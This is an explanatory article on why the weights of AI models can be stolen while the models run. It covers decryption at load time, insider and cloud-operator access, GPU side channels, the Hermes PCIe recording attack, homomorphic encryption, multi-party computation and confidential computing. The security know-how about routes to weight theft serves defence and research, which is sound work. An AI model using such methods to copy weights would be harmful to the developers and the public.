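# Why AI model weights are exposed to theft while in use: decryption, staff access and internet-connected systems

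## What model weights are and where copies of them exist

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called weights. The weights are learned during training, when software repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model, measures the errors in its output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. Running the finished model is called inference. Chips convert a user's question into numbers, multiply those by the weights, one layer after another, and convert the result back into text.

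Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Encrypting weights stored on a disk is routine, but a model is useful only while it runs, and its weights are much harder to protect during that time.

### How large the files are

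The number of weights (also called parameters) and the number of bits used to store each one determine the size of a model's files. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers and then compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits for inference, which slightly reduces quality.

Makers of closed models rarely publish either figure, so an open model gives the better worked example. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format:

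2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

At 16 bits the same model would fill 5.6 TB. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download size as 1.56 TB, slightly more than 4 bits per parameter would require. The 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which accounts for about half the difference, and Moonshot probably kept some parts of the network at higher precision. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, reports that the older Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters and took up 958.52 GB, or close to one byte per parameter.

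Closed models seem to be roughly similar in size. Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Its weights would take up 3 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 12 TB at 16 bits. Files of this size are small by data-centre standards, though large for an office. One big hard drive can hold many copies of Kimi K3, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the model in about three and a half hours. A thief who finds 16-bit weights can also compress them before transferring them.

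### What a thief needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights among all of an AI company's secrets because producing them requires expensive computing, training data and unpublished improvements in method. For computing, the report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the finished weights avoids all of these expenses and needs only the model's architecture and hardware for inference to use them.

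The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. It can be described briefly. Moonshot's public summary of Kimi K3 takes about twenty lines, which list details such as its 93 layers and 896 "experts" (sub-networks), of which the model uses 16 for each token (a word or part of one). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many engineers have to know it and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. A thief who has the weights might not need an engineer's help, since the structure of the weights reveals much of the design.

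Hardware is a more serious obstacle, though only for some thieves. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, but that price assumes chips with enough fast memory to hold the whole model. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* notes that Kimi K3 is too demanding for a MacBook and that Moonshot recommends a "supernode", a large group of tightly linked AI chips. A lone hacker with stolen frontier weights could therefore do little except sell or publish them, while a government or a company with a modest AI data centre could run them immediately.

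Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the owner's controls. The owner can ban a customer's account, monitor what customers ask and filter the answers, but can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and can't recall it. The copy keeps any refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but whoever has it can remove them with further training.

The size of model weights helps defenders, because a thief has to move a very large amount of data out of the system. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the know-how behind better models is scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. RAND gave the size of weights as a reason for thinking they are easier to protect than this know-how.

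### Theft and distillation

Much of the recent news about Chinese companies "stealing" American models concerns distillation, which does not involve copying the weights. To distil a model, a developer sends it a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In their advisory, the agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful in research but object to its use for extracting restricted capabilities, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA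 warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

A distiller collects a model's answers as a customer, without access to its weights, and then pays to train a new set of weights that imitates the original more or less well. Distillation also involves moving much less data than copying the weights. A billion tokens of English is 4 or 5 gigabytes, about 0.3% of the size of Kimi K3's files. This text leaves through the same channel as every other customer's answers, and a defence that looks for transfers of terabytes will miss it.

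A distilled model is also worth less than a stolen copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The US government has an interest in saying so, but the basic point is sound, because an imitation can fall short of the original in ways that its maker did not test, while a stolen copy has the same weights and therefore the same abilities.

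In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's actual weights from its answers. Researchers have done this for the embedding matrix of several OpenAI models, the component that translates between tokens and the model's internal numbers. It is unclear whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model this way. The experts RAND consulted gave answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

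### Where the copies are

Security engineers describe data as at rest while it sits in storage, in transit while it moves between machines, and in use while a processor computes on it. A commercial model is normally in all three states at once, in several places. RAND divides these places into five environments, which a model passes through in roughly the following order.

During training, the weights first exist in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. While in use there, they are spread over thousands of chips and change at every step. Chips fail often in a run of that size, so the training software regularly sends a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, across the network to storage. By the end of training, a series of checkpoints is at rest in storage, and the late ones are nearly as good as the final model. The training team can access them. The cluster's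 administrators, who may work for a cloud provider, can too unless the company has taken steps to prevent it.

For research, staff then load the trained model onto other machines to fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), test it for dangerous abilities or study how it works inside. Each project can put another copy in use and leave altered versions at rest. Companies lose track of copies at this stage, and a thief can take the least protected one even if the main copy is well guarded. RAND treats stray copies as a separate attack route, including forgotten checkpoints and "temporary" copies that a researcher never deleted. Its examples come from outside AI. In one, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen.

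In internal deployment, the company runs the model for its own staff, often before customers get it. The weights are at rest on the servers' disks and in use in the chips' memory. Employees who only query the model don't have a copy of the weights, but the engineers who run the servers may be able to access one.

To serve a model to the public, the company loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, usually in more than one data centre. Each group needs the complete model in memory, and the company copies every new version to every site. These copies are in use day and night. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model, but none of this access gives them the weights. The developer keeps the copies, often on machines that a cloud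 company owns.

Some customers, such as government agencies with secrets to protect, want an on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on their own machines. The developer then sends a copy of the weights to a building it does not control, where the copy is stored and used. The copy's safety depends on the customer's staff and security, and on any technical protections the developer included.

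### Attackers and security levels

How well a company needs to protect these copies depends on who wants to steal them. RAND's report offers a scale for this, and companies and policymakers have adopted its terms. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched the public record for precedents. They identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, compromised suppliers, bribery and soldiers taking over a data centre.

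The experts then helped rate how feasible each attack is, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to these classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort |
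| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

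The scale is a 2024 benchmark based on expert judgement, and it does not measure the security of any actual company. The ratings assume an average technology firm with basic defences. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion because many experts gave no numbers. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some held that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's claim to meet SL4 is therefore more open to dispute than a claim to meet SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework in July 2026 to the protection of research know-how.

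### The window for theft

A model's window for theft is all the people, machines and periods of time through which someone could take a usable copy. An encrypted copy is useless to a thief without the key. If a company kept a single encrypted copy in a vault, gave the key to two people and opened the vault once a year, the window would be very small. It is far larger for a model in commercial service, for three reasons.

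The chips that run a model need its weights decrypted, so plaintext (unencrypted) weights remain in the memory of every machine that serves the model for as long as it runs. For a popular model, that is all the time.

Research increases the number of people and machines with access to the weights, since staff need to work with them and each project tends to bring its own machines. The number of people is partly a choice, because most uses of a model do not require free access to read all of its weights, as RAND observes. RAND's experts disagreed on many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, arguably two, had leaked by early 2024 (Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral).

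Customers reach the model over the internet, so the machines that hold the weights must be connected to it, at least indirectly. RAND treats this as a commercial constraint because customers expect the service to be available online at any hour.

The three facts are also more dangerous in combination. An attacker on another continent who takes over a researcher's account gets whatever access the researcher had. If that includes a server running the model, the weights in its memory are already decrypted.

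## Why weights are decrypted before a model can run

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, would produce gibberish if it did arithmetic on weights encrypted by standard methods, so a server decrypts a model's weights when it starts up. Decrypting them before the arithmetic is close to unavoidable at present, but leaving them decrypted in memory for weeks is a design decision that chip makers could change.

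### Loading a model, step by step

Details vary between companies, but a common arrangement in cloud computing uses two keys. The data key encrypts the weight files. The master key encrypts the data key, and it never leaves the key management system, a service that stores keys and decides which person or machine may use them. A server then loads the model as follows:

1. The server fetches the encrypted weight files from storage, together with the encrypted data key.
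2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key management system, with credentials that identify it as a machine allowed to run the model.
3. The key management system checks the credentials against its rules, decrypts the data key, returns it over an encrypted connection and logs the request.
4. The server's main processor (CPU) decrypts the weight files, usually piece by piece, into the server's ordinary memory.
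5. The server copies the decrypted weights to its GPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so each receives a share.
6. The weights stay in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for as long as the service runs.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, describes HBM during this last stage as a stable, read-only store. The weights don't change while the model serves customers, and one loaded copy may answer millions of requests. The paper also notes that the transfer from CPU to GPU is unencrypted in common deployments. Plaintext weights therefore pass through the server's ordinary memory and internal wiring before they reach HBM, and carelessly written loading software can leave a copy behind.

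Encrypting stored weight files barely slows a model once it is running, so a company can't plausibly blame performance for leaving them unencrypted. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format for encrypted models and compares it with unencrypted files. Encrypted models typically took two to five times as long to load, but they then ran within 6% of normal speed because decryption was already finished. The main side effect was higher CPU memory use, which rose by about 40% with one popular software library and by less than 3% with another.

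### What encryption at rest stops

Encryption at rest protects weights from a thief who gets the file without the key. The thief might find the file on a stolen disk, a discarded drive or a misplaced backup. The thief might also be someone who can copy stored files but has no permission to use the key, such as a cloud provider's storage administrator.

Encryption at rest can't stop anyone who can act as the authorised server. The key management system checks only the server's credentials. An attacker who steals them, takes over a machine that already has them, or has permission to start new servers of the same kind will receive the data key, and the log will show an ordinary request. An engineer who can change the loading software doesn't need to handle the key, because the altered software could also write a decrypted copy of the weights to disk. The company can withdraw a server's permission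 afterwards, but that only prevents future loading and doesn't affect weights the server has already decrypted.

The size of the weights makes them awkward to smuggle out, but it doesn't protect the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. A thief who takes the key still needs the encrypted files, but can steal the two at different times and from different places.

A company could require a person to approve every key release. This is practical for an old checkpoint that researchers open twice a year, but much less practical for a popular commercial model. Servers fail and restart at all hours, new ones start when demand rises, and customers would notice the delay if each server had to wait for a person's approval. Companies therefore have good reason to automate key release for models in service, and the security of the check then depends on the credentials and rules it uses.

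### Weak cryptography and recorded transfers

All of this assumes that the encryption itself is sound. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Three US government bodies had said on December 2 that the discoveries affect some systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

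The announcement matters for model weights mainly because the weight files are sent to every data centre that serves the model, and the data keys are sent to its servers. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted transfer now and decrypt it years later if the encryption method turns out to be breakable. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

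A recorded model loses commercial value as better ones appear, though any dangerous abilities it has will still work. Developers can make eavesdropping harder by encrypting the files with a data key before sending them over an encrypted connection. An eavesdropper who breaks the connection's encryption then also has to break the files' encryption or capture the data key.

Key release also depends on cryptography, because the key management system must tell a genuine server from an impostor. No public information indicates whether the weaknesses affect that check. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The move will protect later transfers, but not any that somebody has already recorded. It also won't protect weights in HBM, because they aren't encrypted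 there.

### Why servers don't decrypt the weights afresh for each token

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPUs read every active weight from HBM and multiply with it. The faster memory on the processor itself is too small to hold the weights. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of HBM but only about 50 MB in its largest on-chip cache.

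A model with 70 billion parameters gives a sense of the speeds involved. At 16 bits each, its weights take up 140 GB, which fits on two H100s with some room to spare. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, list the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second, so the two GPUs together can read the whole model in about 21 milliseconds:

140 GB ÷ (2 × 3,350 GB per second) ≈ 0.021 seconds

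That limits each conversation to roughly 48 tokens per second. The server can handle many conversations together because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for all of them. With a model like Kimi K3, which activates only some of its sub-networks for each token, the server reads fewer weights for a single conversation. But different conversations use different sub-networks, so the server has to keep every sub-network ready.

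Decrypting weights on the CPU is far slower than reading them. When Nvidia introduced a protected mode for the H100 in 2023, CPU encryption limited data transfer between the CPU and GPU to about 4 GB per second. At that speed, 140 GB of weights takes 35 seconds, nearly 1,700 times the 21 milliseconds needed to read them. That delay is tolerable once, when the service starts, but not for every token. Even a system 25 times as fast would need 1.4 seconds per token.

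### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, a server could run a model without decrypting its weights by using homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts (encrypted values), and the holder of the key decrypts the result to get the same answer as ordinary arithmetic, or a close approximation. As of 2026, however, running a large commercial model this way takes far too much computation to be practical.

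Research on running language models on encrypted data mostly uses a scheme called CKKS. It packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and supports only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the packed numbers along. Programmers have to build everything else from these operations, so they use polynomials to approximate functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. A ciphertext can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it in a slow operation called bootstrapping. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted 5,890 bootstraps for one 128-token prompt to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

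The same model has become the usual test case. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 of its layers in sequence on a single GPU with their system, Themis. Software by You and colleagues divides the work among several GPUs automatically, and they compared it with Sylph, an earlier hand-tuned system. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) covers generating the rest of the answer after the model has processed the prompt, which most earlier work had neglected.

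| System | Task on Llama 3 8B | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | one H100 | 366 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt | eight B200s | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Sylph, as cited by You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 seconds |
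| Yu and colleagues | one generated token | GPU | under 100 seconds |

Jayashankar and colleagues report that one B200 processes the same prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption, while their encrypted version took about 2,000 times as long on eight chips. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take nearly 14 hours, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B.

The field is improving quickly. Fan and colleagues' method ran 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method that they adapted to the same model and ran on identical hardware. Custom chips might increase speed further, though by less than hoped. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their eight B200s with simulated specialised chips on smaller workloads, and the best chip design was on average 4.4 times as fast.

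A bigger problem for preventing theft is that every system in the table protects the customer's prompt but leaves the weights in plaintext. *Fiona* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the customer encrypts an input, the server computes on it without being able to read it, and the customer decrypts the answer. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights. A hospital could use such a system to keep patient records from an AI company, but a thief on the company's server would still find the weights unencrypted.

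To hide the weights from the server, their owner would have to encrypt them under a key that the server never receives. This costs more than encrypting prompts, for a reason that lies in the algebra. In CKKS, a ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁). With the secret key s, they satisfy c₀ + c₁s ≈ m, where m is the message. To multiply the message by an unencrypted value p, the server multiplies each half by p and still has a pair. Multiplying it by a second ciphertext (d₀, d₁) is messier:

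(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a result with three parts and a term in s². The server must then convert it back into an ordinary pair, a step called relinearization, using special keys that the owner supplies. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than other operations, and that multiplication and the steps that follow it often account for most of the total.

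When only the prompt is encrypted, the server can handle the weight matrices, which account for most of the arithmetic, with the faster kind of multiplication, between a ciphertext and an unencrypted number. Fan and colleagues need the slower kind, between two ciphertexts, mainly in attention, where the model relates the tokens of the text to one another. If the weights were encrypted, the first multiplication by a weight would produce a ciphertext even if the prompt was unencrypted, and nearly every later use of a weight would multiply two ciphertexts.

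Running a model on encrypted weights would also take much more storage. The format that CKKS requires expands the weights of Llama 3 8B from about 16 GB to 112 TB, before encryption. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this to 982 GB by exploiting repeating patterns in the unencrypted numbers. Encryption hides such patterns by making the numbers look random, so the same method probably wouldn't work on encrypted weights.

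The owner would also need a machine to decrypt the answers, and its key would decrypt the weights too. An attacker who controlled the server might send that machine some of the encrypted weights disguised as an answer. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption does not by itself guarantee that the server did the right computation, so the owner would need a further check.

### Splitting the weights between servers

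Secure multi-party computation divides a secret among several machines so that none of them has all of it. The owner splits each weight into two random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. For instance, if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, a weight of 37 could become 82 and 55, which add up to 137, or 37 after wrapping. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight.

The servers can add two shared values without communicating, since each just adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work. In the standard method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, the servers begin with shares of three prepared numbers: a and b, which are random, and c, which is their product. To multiply x by y, they reveal to each other the differences x − a and y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random and used only once. They then compute shares of the product from

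xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

A language model needs this for enormous numbers of values, so the servers have to exchange a great deal of data in many rounds.

This approach can make theft harder, because someone who copied the entire memory of one server would get only noise and would have to break into the other server too. The protection depends on how separate the two servers are. If they share administrators or vulnerable software, one attack may compromise both. Many research systems split the work between the AI company and its customer. This hides the weights from the customer, but the company still has the original. To protect against theft from its own servers, the company would have to split the weights somewhere safer and keep the original offline.

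*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way. It took about five minutes to generate each token, with three parties that all followed the protocol. PUMA dates from 2023, but the survey finds that cryptographic methods in general are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Most tests use models no larger than BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters.

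Newer work shifts more of the computation to GPUs. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers with one GPU each and prepares much of the cryptographic material in advance, but both that material and the traffic between the servers are still measured in gigabytes per inference. Jayashankar and colleagues cite a system combining the two kinds of cryptography that took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT, even on a local network. Their own purely homomorphic version took 8.8 seconds on eight GPUs.

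### Decrypting inside the chip

A more modest design decrypts the weights only inside the processor. They stay encrypted in high-bandwidth memory, and the chip decrypts each block as it arrives, uses it, then discards the decrypted copy. Because the arithmetic units still work on unencrypted numbers, the design avoids the huge computational overhead of homomorphic encryption.

Current GPUs hold weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in plaintext, even in the protected modes of recent Nvidia chips, which restrict who may read HBM. Jain and colleagues attribute this to speed and call the overhead of encrypting HBM "prohibitive", but they don't measure it. Chip makers have also had less reason to encrypt HBM because it sits in the same package as the processor and is much harder to probe than ordinary memory modules.

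The GPU could do the decryption in software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates, to an order of magnitude, that encrypting all HBM traffic would take about 11% of an H100's computing power. It assumes 75 operations per byte and 3 TB of traffic per second, which comes to 225 trillion operations per second out of a capacity of 1,980 trillion.

That estimate looks too optimistic. The larger figure matches the H100's peak rate for neural-network multiplications, which run on specialised circuits. Those circuits are of little use for standard ciphers, which need general integer and logical operations. You et al. put the H100's rate for 32-bit integer operations at 33.5 trillion per second. At that rate, the encryption would need nearly seven times what the chip can do, even if the chip weren't also running the model. Better code could narrow the gap,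 but software alone seems unlikely to close it.

Dedicated circuits are more promising. *SeDA* (2025) and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) both describe AI chips with built-in engines for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. To decrypt a block of data, the engine encrypts the block's memory address and version number, producing a string of random-looking bits called a pad. The chip then combines the pad with the encrypted block, bit by bit, to recover the original data. The pad doesn't depend on the block's contents, so the engine can prepare it while the block is being fetched from memory, which hides much of the delay. Weights suit this method well because they don't change during inference, so their version numbers can stay fixed.

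A fast AES engine can finish one 16-byte block per clock cycle, or about 27 GB per second at 1.7 GHz. Keeping up with an H100's memory would take around 125 of these engines, which is a lot, but only about one for each of the chip's 132 processing cores. They would take up space and power that a chip maker could otherwise use to make the chip faster.

Measurements so far come from hardware quite different from data-centre GPUs. *YAVIN* (2026) describes a design for small devices in which memory chips do the matrix multiplication and data passing between memory and processor is encrypted. With 8-bit numbers, encryption added 14% to the running time of Llama 3.3 70B, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 557% for GPT-OSS 20B. The slowdown was smallest for models that spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, because encryption took little time compared with the rest of the work. The cipher ran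 at only 23.2 MB per second, so these percentages are a poor guide to the slowdown on a data-centre GPU.

Some commercial processors can already keep data encrypted in memory, including Intel's server CPUs in a mode called TDX. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) finds that this encryption is a major part of the slowdown when language models run in that mode. For phones and similar devices, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a system called TZ-LLM, which decrypts a model's layers as they are needed while other computation continues, reportedly with minimal delay. Both kinds of hardware have only a small fraction of an H100 GPU's memory speed. Still, these examples suggest that GPUs could in principle keep weights encrypted in memory too, and that the remaining obstacles are chip area, power and customer demand.

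On-chip decryption would also need a safe way to deliver the key into the chip, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* identifies as an unsolved part of the software version. If the key could be delivered safely, someone who probed the memory or copied its raw contents from outside the chip would get only ciphertext. But the software that runs the model would still read decrypted weights through the decryption engine, and so would any other program an attacker managed to run on the GPU with the same permissions.

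## Who can read weights on a running server, and what confidential computing prevents

Once a server has decrypted a model's weights and loaded them into memory, anyone who can read that memory can copy them without a key. On an ordinary server, that includes the people who administer the physical machine, and sometimes others who share it or have physical access to it. Confidential computing, a set of security features built into recent processors, prevents most of these people from reading the weights. Physical attacks can still defeat it, and it can't fix weaknesses in the software it protects.

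### Administrators and cloud operators

AI companies often run their models in virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. The physical server, called the host, runs a program called a hypervisor that divides the hardware among virtual machines. The AI company controls the software inside its virtual machine, while the provider's administrators control the host.

Without special protection, those administrators can read the weights using their normal access. A GPU exposes its memory and control registers to the host through address windows on PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that host administrators can freely read and change both the memory and the registers. The hypervisor can also read the virtual machine's ordinary memory, which the weights pass through on their way to the GPU.

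The cloud operator, or an attacker who takes over one of its administrators' accounts, can access the weights as easily as the AI company's own server engineers can, even if company policy doesn't count cloud staff as insiders. A company that owns its data centres doesn't depend on a cloud operator, but its own host administrators have the same access.

### Other customers and neighbouring GPUs

Cloud providers sometimes rent one GPU to several customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits a chip into instances, each with its own cores and memory. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that the instances still share one component, a small cache that stores recent address lookups. A program in one instance can crowd the cache to slow lookups in another, where a second program reads the delays as zeros and ones. On a commercial cloud, the researchers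 sent data between instances this way at 31 kilobits per second, with about 0.2% of the bits wrong.

Both programs have to cooperate, so the attacker first needs a trojan running in the victim's instance, perhaps hidden in machine-learning software. The shared cache only gives the trojan a way to send data out. At 31 kilobits per second, sending the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take more than 12 years, but sending a 32-byte data key would take less than a hundredth of a second, if the trojan could find one.

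Zhang and colleagues don't report the much more serious attack that Jain and colleagues attribute to their paper, in which a machine with no part in running the model copies a GPU's entire memory over idle PCIe capacity. They did build a tool on top of Nvidia's driver that copies GPU memory, but they used it to study how GPUs organise their memory. Modifying a driver normally requires administrator rights on the host, so the tool illustrates what a host administrator can do, which is far more than a neighbouring customer can.

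Most other attacks between customers reveal what a neighbour is doing but not the neighbour's data. They use side channels, which are leaks of information through timing or some other side effect. Zhang and colleagues could tell with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was running. Jin, Guo and Zhang spied on activity across virtual machines that shared a GPU. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes an attack on the way MIG divides another cache.

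GPUBreach, an attack published in 2026, uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. An earlier Rowhammer attack on GPUs could only damage a model, cutting its accuracy by up to 80%, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is, and this can let the attacker read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory. CyberInsider reports that Google paid the researchers a bounty and that Nvidia said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer. The researchers demonstrated the attack on GDDR6, a type of memory used in graphics and workstation cards, whereas the chips that run the largest models use HBM.

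An AI company can avoid most of these attacks by not sharing GPUs. Jain and colleagues point out that large models typically fill whole servers anyway.

A large model also needs several GPUs, connected by Nvidia's fast link, NVLink. If another customer's GPU is on the same link, the two may affect each other. *NVBleed* (2025) describes performance counters, readable by ordinary users, that leaked information about other applications' NVLink traffic. Jain and colleagues argue that a neighbouring GPU might read the weights directly, but the study they cite is about RDMA, a method for reading another server's memory over a network, and they don't demonstrate the attack on NVLink.

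### Physical access to the server

*Hermes Attack* (2020) is the clearest demonstration of theft from hardware. The researchers attached a commercial PCIe analyser to a server and recorded the traffic between its CPU and GPU while it ran image-recognition models. From the recordings, they rebuilt each model, including its weights, in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies scored the same as the originals on 10,000 test images.

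The attack worked because the traffic was unencrypted and the researchers could open the server. To steal a large language model this way, a thief would also need to have the recorder in place before the server loads the model, because the full set of weights crosses PCIe only during loading. A server that runs undisturbed for weeks gives a thief few chances, although each restart or model update creates another.

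Reading HBM directly is much harder. Gu and colleagues consider probing it technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing runs software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory and code are shielded from the machine's operating system and administrators. Nvidia has sold GPUs with this feature since the H100. The GPU has to work with a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets.

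On an H100, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Measured boot. The GPU starts from code that nobody can alter after manufacture. Each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and the GPU records hashes (digital fingerprints) of what it loaded. The CPU does the same for the software in the confidential virtual machine.
2. Key agreement. The Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 separate keys from it, for different types of traffic and directions of travel.
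3. Attestation. The GPU produces a signed report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The signing key depends on a secret fused into the chip and on the firmware itself, so altered firmware can't produce the same signature. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia, that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificate and that the measurements match an approved list.
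4. Key release. The company's key management system examines the reports from both the CPU and the GPU. It sends the key for the weights only if the hardware is genuine and the virtual machine is running code that the company has approved.
5. Loading. The virtual machine decrypts the weight files in its protected memory, encrypts them again with one of the keys from step 2, and puts them in a shared staging area. The GPU collects them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
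6. Isolation. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most control registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In normal mode, about 8% of reads returned data. In confidential mode, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. The researchers called on Nvidia to explain what those addresses contain.

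Attestation makes stolen credentials much less useful, because a thief would also need a machine that passes attestation while running approved code.

| Who is trying to read the weights | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Host administrator | Blocks direct reading of CPU and GPU memory |
| Cloud operator | Also blocks the hypervisor, though the operator can still shut the machine down |
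| Another customer | Blocks direct reading, but some side channels may remain |
| Another GPU on the same link | Blocks direct reading; encrypts NVLink traffic on Blackwell chips but not on the older Hopper generation |
| Someone with physical access | Makes PCIe recordings unreadable, but doesn't stop attacks on memory chips |
| Anyone who can log in to the confidential virtual machine | Doesn't stop them |

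Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's software encrypts the commands sent to the GPU but leaves their labels and queue positions readable in the staging area. A compromised host can therefore still follow the GPU's activity and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. These flaws don't expose the weights, but they show that the isolation is incomplete. The researchers reported them to Nvidia.

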